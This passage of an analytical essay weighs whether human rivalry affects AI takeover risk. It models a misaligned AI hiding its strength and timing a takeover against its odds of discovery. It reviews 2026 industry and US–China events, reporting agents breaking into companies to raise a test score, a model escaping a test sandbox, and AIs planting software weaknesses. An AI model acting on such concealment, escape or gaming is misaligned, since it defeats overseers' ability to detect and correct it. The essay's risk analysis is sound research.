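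The result also depends on the formula squaring *a* and *u*, which makes a given advantage in strength fairly decisive. Without the squares, an AI ten times as strong as humanity would win 91% of the time against a united world and 97% against a divided one. Division would lower humanity's chance of winning by less than one percentage point only if the AI were at least about 70 times as strong. Someone who thinks luck plays a large part in conflicts should therefore require a much bigger gap in strength before accepting the claim.

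Human divisions might also not matter if the takeover is fast. Suppose an AI half as strong as humanity could finish its takeover in a day, and that in one day no group of governments, friendly or hostile, could use more than a fifth of the world's strength against it. Then *u* is 0.2 and the AI has an 86% chance of success whether or not governments get along. Friendly governments would have no time to make use of their good relations during the takeover, but they could start with a higher *u* if they had already agreed on a joint plan for shutting down data centres.

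In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies theories of war between states to a possible war between humans and AIs. He says those theories don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less from a conflict as the gap in power grows. He therefore limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, a category he thinks covers a wide range of abilities.

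### If AI passes through the middle

The main objection to the irrelevance claim is that AI may not become overwhelmingly strong all at once. If its abilities rise smoothly, some misaligned AI will be moderately strong before any is overwhelmingly strong, and it may attempt a takeover then. Bostrom thought that one project could get far enough ahead of the rest to achieve its goals on a global scale. Brundage, reviewing Bostrom's book, took this possibility seriously but thought Bostrom had hardly settled the matter, and noted that some researchers were unconvinced. Rendall and colleagues also allow that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states and societies to adapt.

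A moderately strong AI faces a harder decision. In the theory Goldstein uses, fighting destroys resources, so there is usually a way to divide them that both sides would prefer to war. They may still fight if they disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep a deal. Both problems look severe here. It is hard to measure what an AI can do, and an AI that is quickly growing stronger can't easily convince anyone that it will still honour today's terms next year. Humans who see it growing have a reason to attack while they can, and if the AI expects this, it has a reason to hide its strength or strike first.

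Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the middle period will be short. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, they point out that a person takes decades to raise and train, whereas a company can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as it has. An AI population could therefore grow as much in minutes as a human population does in centuries. They guess that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at once in August 2025. So they expect that soon after AIs become capable enough for a million of them to take over, a million will be running.

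This is a good argument that a lack of numbers won't hold an AI back for long, but it is weaker on the other things that make up strength. A million copies would still need factories, weapons and robots, or control over people who have them. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that an AI could take over existing machines and use them to build better ones, which is plausible but would take longer than copying a file. The argument also doesn't rule out several years in which AIs are numerous and useful but not yet clever enough to win, however many copies there are.

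### When an AI would choose to act

A better reply to the objection is that a patient AI would pass through the middle without trying anything. Cold Takes compares misaligned AIs to a population on the verge of revolt. People who hate their government mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks and wait until they can band together with a real chance of winning. AIs that waited like this would look well behaved, so humans would keep making more of them and giving them more to do.

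In Shulman's version, the takeover may then be no more than a government giving an order to its largely automated armed forces and finding that they don't obey. He saw no prospect of a human resistance winning after that, and told Patel that if people prevented the takeover, they would have done it much earlier.

But an AI that waits risks being replaced by a newer model or discovered by humans, as Shulman described. AIs with different goals may also compete over when the takeover happens.

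Suppose an AI has *a* = 0.5 and would reach *a* = 10 if it waited, but there is a chance *d* that someone discovers or replaces it first. If it cares only about succeeding, it should wait when (1 − *d*) times its later chance of winning is greater than its chance today. The table shows how human divisions affect this choice, using the values of *p* worked out above.

| Chance of discovery or replacement *d* | Against a united humanity | Against a divided humanity |
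|---|---|---|
| 10% | Waits, and succeeds 89% of the time | Waits, and succeeds 90% of the time |
| 50% | Waits, and succeeds 50% of the time | Acts now, and succeeds 74% of the time |
| 90% | Acts now, and succeeds 20% of the time | Acts now, and succeeds 74% of the time |

The irrelevance claim holds in the first row. An AI that can hide safely will wait until it is overwhelmingly strong, and human politics then hardly matters, however slowly AI has improved. Human politics matters a lot in the other rows. In the middle row, the AI prefers to wait if the world is united, because its chance of success today is so poor. Half the time, waiting gives humans the chance to catch it. If the world is divided, the AI does better to move at once. The risk of discovery at which it stops waiting is about 80% in a united world and about 26% in a divided one.

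A smooth rise in AI ability isn't enough to defeat the claim that human divisions are irrelevant. The critic must also show that AIs face some pressure to act early. That pressure depends largely on how well people can detect misaligned AIs and how often they replace them. The calculation leaves out an AI that would rather strike a deal than risk everything on a takeover, a preference Goldstein would want to encourage. It also assumes that the AI knows its own chances, but an overconfident AI might attack a united world too soon and lose.

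Human rivalry may explain even a patient AI's later strength. Shulman thought that governments would authorise huge automated industries and armies mainly because they distrusted one another. A country a year or two ahead of its rivals could put off building robot forces that might one day overthrow it, but would find it harder to keep delaying once the others caught up. Human divisions might make no difference on the day of the takeover because they had already helped to make *a* so large.

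### How quickly AI might leave the middle

How soon AI could move past the middle of the table depends on how much it speeds up its own development. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of participants thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

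Some of that acceleration may have begun. AI coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering, which Rendall and colleagues think is arguably the early stage of a cycle in which AI helps build better AI. They also report the sceptics' reply that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much. Such delays slow factories and armies more than software, so an AI might become far cleverer some time before it became far stronger.

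Heavy use of AI in engineering doesn't settle how fast research will go. A more direct test would be to ask a model to invent a training method as good as a recent human one it hadn't seen. A model that could do this reliably might cause a sudden jump in progress on its own, while one that only carried out other people's ideas faster would probably produce a more gradual rise.

The speed of a takeoff also depends on what governments do beforehand. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines a proposed deal in which the United States and China would pause software progress around 2030, at the brink of an intelligence explosion, but keep building computers. Total computing power would be about 100 times greater by 2033 and 10,000 times greater by 2040. One estimate is that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion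 that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. The two countries would then face a much faster takeoff just after they had stopped trusting each other.

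## Whether rivalry makes developers less careful in practice

The race models predict that competition will make developers hurry, spend less on safety, hide more and let fewer outsiders check their work. Companies and governments have competed hard over AI since late 2022, long enough to compare these predictions with their behavior. The prediction about speed fits well, but the evidence on safety effort, secrecy and outside scrutiny is mixed. Much of the pressure has come from commercial competitors rather than foreign ones.

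### Speed

Many people who build these systems say that competition stops them from slowing down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It said that each company and each country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools that a slowdown would need, because those tools don't exist yet, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

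This is good evidence, but executives who blame their rivals for their own speed are also excusing themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Changes in OpenAI's testing times also suggest that rivalry makes developers less careful. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to check some new models, and that people familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That may be partly true, but some failures take a long time to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered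 only two months into testing.

Companies have also paused training or withheld a model when something frightened them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Modal Labs while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause its training. In April, Anthropic had announced but not released Claude Mythos, a model that had found security flaws people had missed for nearly two decades. In both cases the danger was already visible and could have badly damaged the company, so neither shows how a developer would treat a hidden flaw.

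In September the heads of several companies said openly that the pace was too fast. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later Amodei published his call for a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported. But agreeing that everyone should slow down commits a chief executive to little. A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published that month went further and called for a pacing framework that the laboratories would negotiate together at once and that third parties could verify.

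Most of this pressure was commercial. Amodei blamed a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". Karpf agreed with that sentence but rejected Amodei as the person to set the pace. Karpf described a few lightly regulated companies racing for market share and investors' money. China came up mainly as a reason the United States could not slow down alone. Axios reported that laboratories and policymakers feared doing so would cede the lead in AI to China.

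### Regulation

The US government has used competition with China as an argument against regulation that might slow AI development. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, the Trump administration declared it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's aim to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning.

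Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe each month gained in developing AI does more for national security than any risk reduction oversight could achieve. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation by the states, after proponents warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China, but the moratorium never became law.

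Abiri argues that a country that gives up safety rules to gain a few months may soon lose that advantage, because the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. He adds that good rules needn't slow developers down, because companies say that clear governance streamlines their work and uncertainty about liability holds them back. Some of his evidence comes from environmental regulation of other industries and may not apply to AI. If he is right, governments could regulate AI without falling behind. But officials who believe that rules slow developers down will resist them anyway, and that belief is enough to produce the upstream effect.

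AI companies have made some of the argument themselves. In its 2025 submission to the government, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that OpenAI has cited the race with China when opposing rules on the use of copyrighted material. Those rules have little to do with AI safety, and a company that cites China against them would probably look for another reason to oppose them if China were not competing.

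Companies facing the same competitors have also asked for different rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's proposal for governing advanced AI. It found the proposal far more detailed on how federal law should override state law than on how to measure the risks, set thresholds or create bodies to do the assessing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong, and said that transparency alone was no longer sufficient. Competition therefore doesn't dictate a company's position on regulation. Anthropic may be more worried about the risks, or it may expect to cope with strict rules better than its rivals would.

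The government has not been consistent either. According to Axios, the abilities of Mythos pushed the administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that President Trump also issued an executive order on AI, but that Amodei wanted it to go further and require testing for dangers such as loss of control. By September Trump was again dismissing such dangers, saying that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

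Yet the same administration repeatedly loosened export controls on powerful chips, and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. The policy is also hard to reconcile with the case against regulation, because a government that thought a few months' lead was worth giving up safety rules for would not normally let its rival buy the means to catch up. National rivalry seems to have influenced policy more when it supported what American companies already wanted.

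### Effort spent on safety

No public figures show how much each company spends on safety, so the evidence is mostly company promises and staff departures. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Less than a year later it disbanded the team. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead it, resigned. He wrote, without mentioning China, that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

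Leike then went to work on alignment at Anthropic, and he signed the July 2026 statement while working there. His move slightly supports Amodei's view that companies compete for staff who care about safety, since he needed a rival company to move to.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous models, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions would make the adjustment harder to abuse, but a careless rival could still make OpenAI less careful, as the race models predict.

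Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to studying and addressing risks, but he gives no number. Even a number could mislead. If a company doubles its safety staff in a year while the work of checking its systems triples, it can truthfully report record spending on safety even though it has a third less staff relative to the work. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misalignment at OpenAI, raised a similar concern in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*. He worried that work on the risks would fail to keep up with new models, and that margins for error would shrink "under international competitive pressures". He is one of the few insiders who specifically blame rivalry between countries.

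Governments have cut safety work for reasons unrelated to China. Early in 2025, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme targeted all federal employees still on probation. Rendall and colleagues note that this covered most of the government's AI staff, including people working on safety. A government that was seriously racing would have wanted to keep its AI staff.

### Secrecy

In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others thought training should stop.

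A company that keeps such a model off the market is showing some restraint, because it gives up revenue and lets rivals win customers. But it can still use the model to write code and do research, so it keeps much of the competitive benefit while outsiders learn little about the risk. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and OpenAI's agents had already demonstrated this by attacking other companies from inside a test. If developers keep their best models to themselves, the first dangerous system may be one that the public has never seen, and wide use inside a company might be enough for it to cause harm.

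Companies may stay silent about incidents for reasons other than rivalry, though rivalry does give them a motive to hide their methods. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two incidents involving OpenAI that came to light after the fact. OpenAI did not report one of them, which happened in May 2026 and involved the software service RubyGems. It has not said whether it reported the other, a breach of an Australian government health portal in June, to the EU's AI Office. The institute thinks unclear law may be part of the reason, because a single definition determines what companies have to report. Embarrassment and fear of lawsuits could also be reasons, and both would apply even to a company with no competitors.

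Competition has made some developers more open. Chinese companies often publish the weights of their models, and they promote this partly by saying that security teams can inspect and adapt them. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, it used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful for the work. But openness also lets anyone remove a model's safeguards or run it without supervision, so a race could be dangerous even if the companies in it published everything.

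### Outside scrutiny

The best evidence that competing developers can still give outside evaluators access comes from late 2026. In October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access much like its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. About a month later OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

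Two fierce competitors did this within weeks of each other, though no law required it. That looks much more like Amodei's race to the top than like the race in the models. The companies might also have been responding to the summer's accidents or trying to get ahead of regulation. Competition could still weaken the arrangements through the redactions, because a reader can't easily tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or a finding the company disliked. A company that fell behind might also regret letting outsiders in, and only its own promises would bind it to the decision.

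The clearest example of state pressure is the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, in which the government attacked a developer's right to set limits on the use of its models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and turned to OpenAI. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

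The limits in question covered what people might do with the models rather than what the models might do by themselves. But the majority on the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A developer would use that same ability to correct or withdraw a misaligned system that an army had come to depend on. If governments insist on models that developers cannot influence after delivery, they may remove one of the few ways of stopping such a system. The case also shows how commercial and state pressure can combine, since a government can more easily punish a company for its scruples when a competitor can take over the work.

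It is less clear that fear of China caused the dispute, because a defence ministry might refuse to let a supplier restrict its weapons even if it had no great-power rival.

### Whether China is racing

Much of the American argument depends on China trying to get to superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, who concludes that this narrative has been constructed and promoted almost entirely by US-associated actors. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and that the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States.

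Chinese officials have written about losing control of AI. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, gives the history. In September 2024 the country's internet regulator oversaw a safety framework whose drafters would not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later a new version added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. In May 2026 regulators issued AI agent guidelines that require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. In July President Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control".

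*What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a more recent Chinese framework warns of a self-accelerating trend in AI. This is close to what Western researchers call an intelligence explosion, so it is no longer plausible that Chinese officials are unaware of the idea.

These documents don't prove that China is holding back. Governments often publish principles they don't follow, and a state that understood an intelligence explosion might want one to happen. According to the Reuters story carried by CNA (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, which is a reason both to regulate it and to keep building it. Thorbecke writes that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering".

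China is also competing hard in the ordinary sense. Bloomberg Intelligence counts nearly 1,000 Chinese large language models. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a one-trillion-yuan investment announcement by the Bank of China and a Reuters report that Beijing had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Chinese systems are not obviously safer, either. In August 2026, Moonshot's model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

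Ó hÉigeartaigh seems right that the evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence is thin, and that American companies were racing each other anyway. But China's behaviour so far may reflect its shortage of chips more than its intentions. A country that doubts it can win has little reason to announce that it is racing. China's attitude could also change in response to American behaviour, including talk of a race. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced US models could seriously threaten the country's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security in all areas.

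### The talks of autumn 2026

The two governments did talk, with limited results. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI, along with the incident channel that Amodei later welcomed, according to Axios. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". Thorbecke noted in a later column that Trump gave no details and that the Chinese account repeated Xi's phrase about human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

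Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend that understanding to other military decisions. None of the announced results limits what either country may train or how quickly. The incident channel is the most practical result because it could help one government believe the other's warning about an escaped AI. It matters for the upstream effect mainly if officials use it for near misses as well as disasters. Thorbecke had asked for broader channels that would let companies and researchers on both sides share safety information directly.

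### The Manhattan Project

Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. But the people who built the first atomic bombs took at least one catastrophic risk very seriously, even though they worked in almost total secrecy and under more intense rivalry than any AI company does.

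In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might set off a nuclear reaction in the air or the sea and destroy all life on Earth. Robert Oppenheimer thought this serious enough to travel to Michigan and tell Arthur Compton, who was in charge of much of the research. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton recalled thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. They agreed that the work should go ahead only if calculations showed that this could not happen. Hans Bethe soon found that it was extremely unlikely, and others checked again before the first test in July 1945.

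The United States had exploded five atomic bombs by August 1946, when Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They showed that burning air would lose energy as radiation faster than the reactions could supply it, so that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". They also called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

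In the terms of the race models, Compton preferred a rival's victory to a shared disaster, even when the rival was Hitler. But the check took only a few theorists working on paper, and it did not delay the bomb. The Army was less thorough about precautions that would have taken time or compromised secrecy. It monitored fallout from the first test and had trucks ready for an evacuation, but it did not warn the people who lived nearby.

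Secrecy also created dangers of its own. In his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described how workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were preparing to store material in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because the Army had not told them how it behaved. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there knew the facts. The officers relented, and engineers redesigned parts of the plant. Oppenheimer had enough authority to break the secrecy, but dissenters were less successful. In July 1945, seventy scientists signed Leo Szilard's petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms. Truman probably never saw it, and the scientists could not publish it as the AI employees of 2026 could publish theirs.

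The haste continued after the race with Germany ended. Oppenheimer told a government hearing in 1954 that his laboratory had never worked harder to speed up than between Germany's surrender and the bombing of Japan. The war with Japan was still going on, and officials wanted a result in time for the Potsdam conference with Stalin and Churchill, but it was clear by then that no enemy was close to a bomb. A large project with money, momentum and a government waiting for results can keep hurrying long after its original rival is out of the race.

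Konopinski and his colleagues could use known physics to check whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A similar check is harder for AI developers, who have no accepted way to calculate whether a new model will turn against them. They have to rely on long testing and on research into how models work internally, and competitors might use that time to get ahead.

### What the record leaves open

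Nobody can measure how much of the carelessness comes from rivalry, since we can't observe how one careful organisation would have developed AI without competitors. Comparing OpenAI in 2023 with OpenAI in 2025 doesn't isolate the effect of rivalry, because the company's size, revenue, number of products and experience of testing them all increased along with competition. Any of these other changes could have shortened the tests. Differences between companies are also hard to interpret, because people who worry about AI tend to choose employers who share their worry.

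People would have reasons to hurry even without rivals. Amodei begins his call for a slowdown by recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Investors would still want returns. Axios estimated that about 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so a president might be afraid to slow AI development even if China were not competing.

Commercial and national motives are especially hard to separate because the same people have both. An executive who tells Congress that regulation would help China may believe it and also stand to make a lot of money if Congress agrees. Anthropic, which argues that democracies must lead in AI, is one of the companies that would provide that lead. Officials who repeat such arguments may be responding to China, to the companies or to the stock market.

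A binding agreement between the United States and China would partly test whether national rivalry makes developers less careful. If American companies kept cutting their testing time after a verified Chinese slowdown, the main pressure would have to come from one another or from their investors. If they slowed down too, national rivalry would look like a larger part of the cause, although the agreement itself might have forced them to.

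## Whether the claim of irrelevance holds only during a takeover attempt

Nobody knows how much of developers' carelessness comes from rivalry, but a rough estimate is enough to test a claim as strong as irrelevance. If human conflict meaningfully changes P(B), the chance that someone builds and deploys a dangerous system, then it matters even if the takeover itself lasts only a few hours. Arguments about how easily a superintelligence would defeat us can't rule this out, because they are about P(S given B), the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds once such a system is deployed.

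### The two factors with numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose P(B) is 0.2 if the main companies and governments get along, and 0.4 if they are bitter rivals. In the fast case, an attempt succeeds 99% of the time whether or not humanity is united. In the slow case, it succeeds 50% of the time against a united humanity and 80% of the time against a divided one.

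| | Risk without rivalry | Risk with rivalry | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeover | 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198 | 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.396 | 0.198 |
| Slow takeover | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.22 |

In the fast case, the irrelevance claim is right about the attempt, and rivalry still doubles the risk. All of the increase is upstream.

In the slow case, the increase of 0.22 has three parts:

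- Rivalry makes a dangerous system more likely. This would add 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 even if humanity then united against it.
- Rivalry makes an attempt more likely to succeed. This would add 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 even if no extra systems appeared.
- The extra systems also face a divided humanity, which adds another 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

The third part depends on both effects, so governments could eliminate it by removing either one. Removing only the upstream effect would lower the risk from 0.32 to 0.16, and removing only the downstream effect would lower it to 0.20.

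The upstream effect alone is about twice as large in the fast case (0.198 against 0.10), because a united humanity defeats half of the takeover attempts in the slow case and so survives half of developers' mistakes. In the fast case, mistakes can't be corrected later, so nearly every extra dangerous system ends in a takeover. Someone who is sure that takeover will be fast should therefore worry more about an arms race's effect on developers, even though they can ignore its effect on the defence.

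The example assumes that rivalry raises P(B). If a long American lead or the threat of sabotage lowered P(B) to 0.1 instead, the risk in the fast case would fall to 0.099. Rivalry would then be helpful, so it would still be relevant.

### When conflict is irrelevant upstream too

P(B) is roughly the chance *w* that someone builds an AI powerful enough to take over, multiplied by the chance *m* that this AI is misaligned and inclined to try. Conflict is irrelevant upstream only if it affects neither *w* nor *m*.

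Conflict would not affect *m* if alignment were so hard that no realistic amount of care would help, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe about current techniques. In that case *m* is near 1 for careful and careless developers alike, and conflict matters only through whether anyone builds the AI. That could still be a very large effect. If friendly governments would enforce a ban well enough to keep *w* at 0.3, and hostile ones would let it rise to 0.9, conflict would triple the risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose halting dangerous advances until development can proceed without such risks, and a halt of that kind depends heavily on relations between states.

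A pessimist about alignment who thinks conflict is wholly irrelevant must also believe that someone will build the AI whatever governments do. Fewer people believe this than are pessimistic about alignment. For example, one reader who commented on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* put the chance of extinction, or of losing any real control over the future, at 98% if the major laboratories carry on roughly as they are. But the reader still wanted governments to restrict AI research, and thought any delay gave humanity more time to find a way out.

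Care may also be able to reduce a high risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving some computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts it to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%.

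Both results are close to what we would expect if the extra safety work halved the hazard, which is the rate of danger summed over time. Halving the hazard raises the chance of survival to its square root. The table applies that rule to a wider range of starting points than Gan's two.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Chance with half the hazard | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
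| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 25% | 13% | 12 |
| 75% | 50% | 25 |
| 99% | 90% | 9 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 1 |

Safety work helps most when the danger is already high, and it still helps considerably when disaster is 99% likely. So a person who thinks disaster is 99% likely in a race can't conclude from that estimate alone that the race does no harm. They would also need a reason to think more safety work wouldn't reduce the hazard, such as a belief that researchers are working on the wrong problem.

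The policy takes computing power from customers, so it doesn't delay new capabilities. Gan found that it performs within one percentage point of the best policy he tested that also cuts capability research. A government afraid of falling behind China would therefore have little reason to object to it, but a company afraid of losing customers to a competitor would have a strong reason to.

Kokotajlo, the forecaster who wrote about the conquistadors, thinks alignment is hard but probably solvable, which puts him in the middle of the table. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he calls loss of control more likely than not under current race conditions, but puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% if the United States and China carry out his group's plan for a long slowdown. He doesn't think a few months of extra work would be enough, because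 a capable misaligned AI could hide its failures from tests, developers might have to halt and restart training several times on the way to superintelligence, and each precaution takes extra resources.

If he is right, small changes in rivalry might not matter, although large ones would. For example, if alignment took ten years and a race left developers only two, better relations that gave them six more months would not help unless they led to a much longer slowdown. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Kokotajlo's colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that their proposal to cap the share of computing power spent on capability research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent a takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

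At the other extreme, alignment could be so easy that ordinary training reliably gives AIs the goals their developers intended. Haste would then do no harm, and *m* would be near zero even in the most hostile race. But this would have to be true for every developer with enough computing power, including the most rushed and least competent. The attacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 suggest that alignment isn't yet that easy even for a leading company.

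A breakthrough might also come before rivalry had any effect. The reader who put the risk at 98% worried that researchers would discover and publish a learning algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Another reader replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is true, the breakthrough will probably happen at a company that has been racing for years, where rivalry will already have affected staff, secrecy and testing. Even if someone outside the industry found the algorithm, relations between states would affect who ran it first. This exception might have been realistic in 2010, but it is hard to see how it could apply now.

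### Rivalry between deployment and the attempt

The upstream stage ends when someone deploys the first dangerous system, but the AI may wait years before it attempts a takeover. During those years, rivalry can worsen the decisions of people who don't know they are in danger.

The clearest example is the automated factories and armies that Shulman expected distrustful governments to authorise. In his interview with Patel, he added that a country left out of this industrial growth would be helpless against one that took part. The danger would remain even if a government built only factories, because AIs would run them and could later use them against people.

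Patel objected that nobody would be naive enough to give one AI control of all the robots. Shulman answered that in this scenario humans have already lost control of the software, because earlier AIs helped write the robots' programs and deliberately left weaknesses in them. Patel then recalled a human precedent in Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, who had shown how a programmer could hide a way into other people's machines.

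By the definitions used here, this is a downstream effect, because the dangerous AIs already exist. But it does not depend on whether humans are united when the AIs attempt a takeover. Suppose that the AIs succeed 99% of the time if automated armies exist and 20% of the time if they don't, regardless of human unity during the attempt. Suppose also that rival states build such armies with probability 0.9 and friendly states with probability 0.3. The AIs then succeed about 91% of the time if states are rivals and 44% of the time if they are friendly. These numbers are also invented, but they show that human conflict can matter in the months or years before an attempt even if it is irrelevant during the attempt itself.

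Shulman's argument is weakest in assuming that friendly states would hold back from building robots. Robots are useful, so companies would want to build them even in a world without enemies. In the slowdown that Kokotajlo's group recommends, the United States and China cooperate, yet the economy still roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. If friendly states built automated armies or their industrial equivalent with probability 0.8, the AIs would succeed 83% of the time and rivalry would add only eight percentage points. Cooperation might help more by giving people time to check the AIs before handing them the factories.

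Shulman also noticed that the same distrust could act at both stages. If the great powers trust each other too little to take precautions, he argued, then lagging states may also be willing to trade with an AI that has escaped. Multiplying average estimates of the two factors would then understate the risk. In the slow case above, suppose the friendly and hostile worlds seem equally likely. P(B) averages 0.3 and the chance of success averages 0.65, which multiply to 0.195. The actual risk is 0.21, the average of 0.10 and 0.32. It is higher because two-thirds of the dangerous systems appear in the hostile world, where they are more likely to win.

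The formula still holds, since P(S given B) is 0.70 once we allow for this. But a forecaster would slightly underestimate the danger by asking one group of experts about building and another about defence, then multiplying their answers.

### Smaller wars

Most writing about AI and war concerns the great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) looks at other wars, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving armed groups. There were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946, so even small effects from each could add up.

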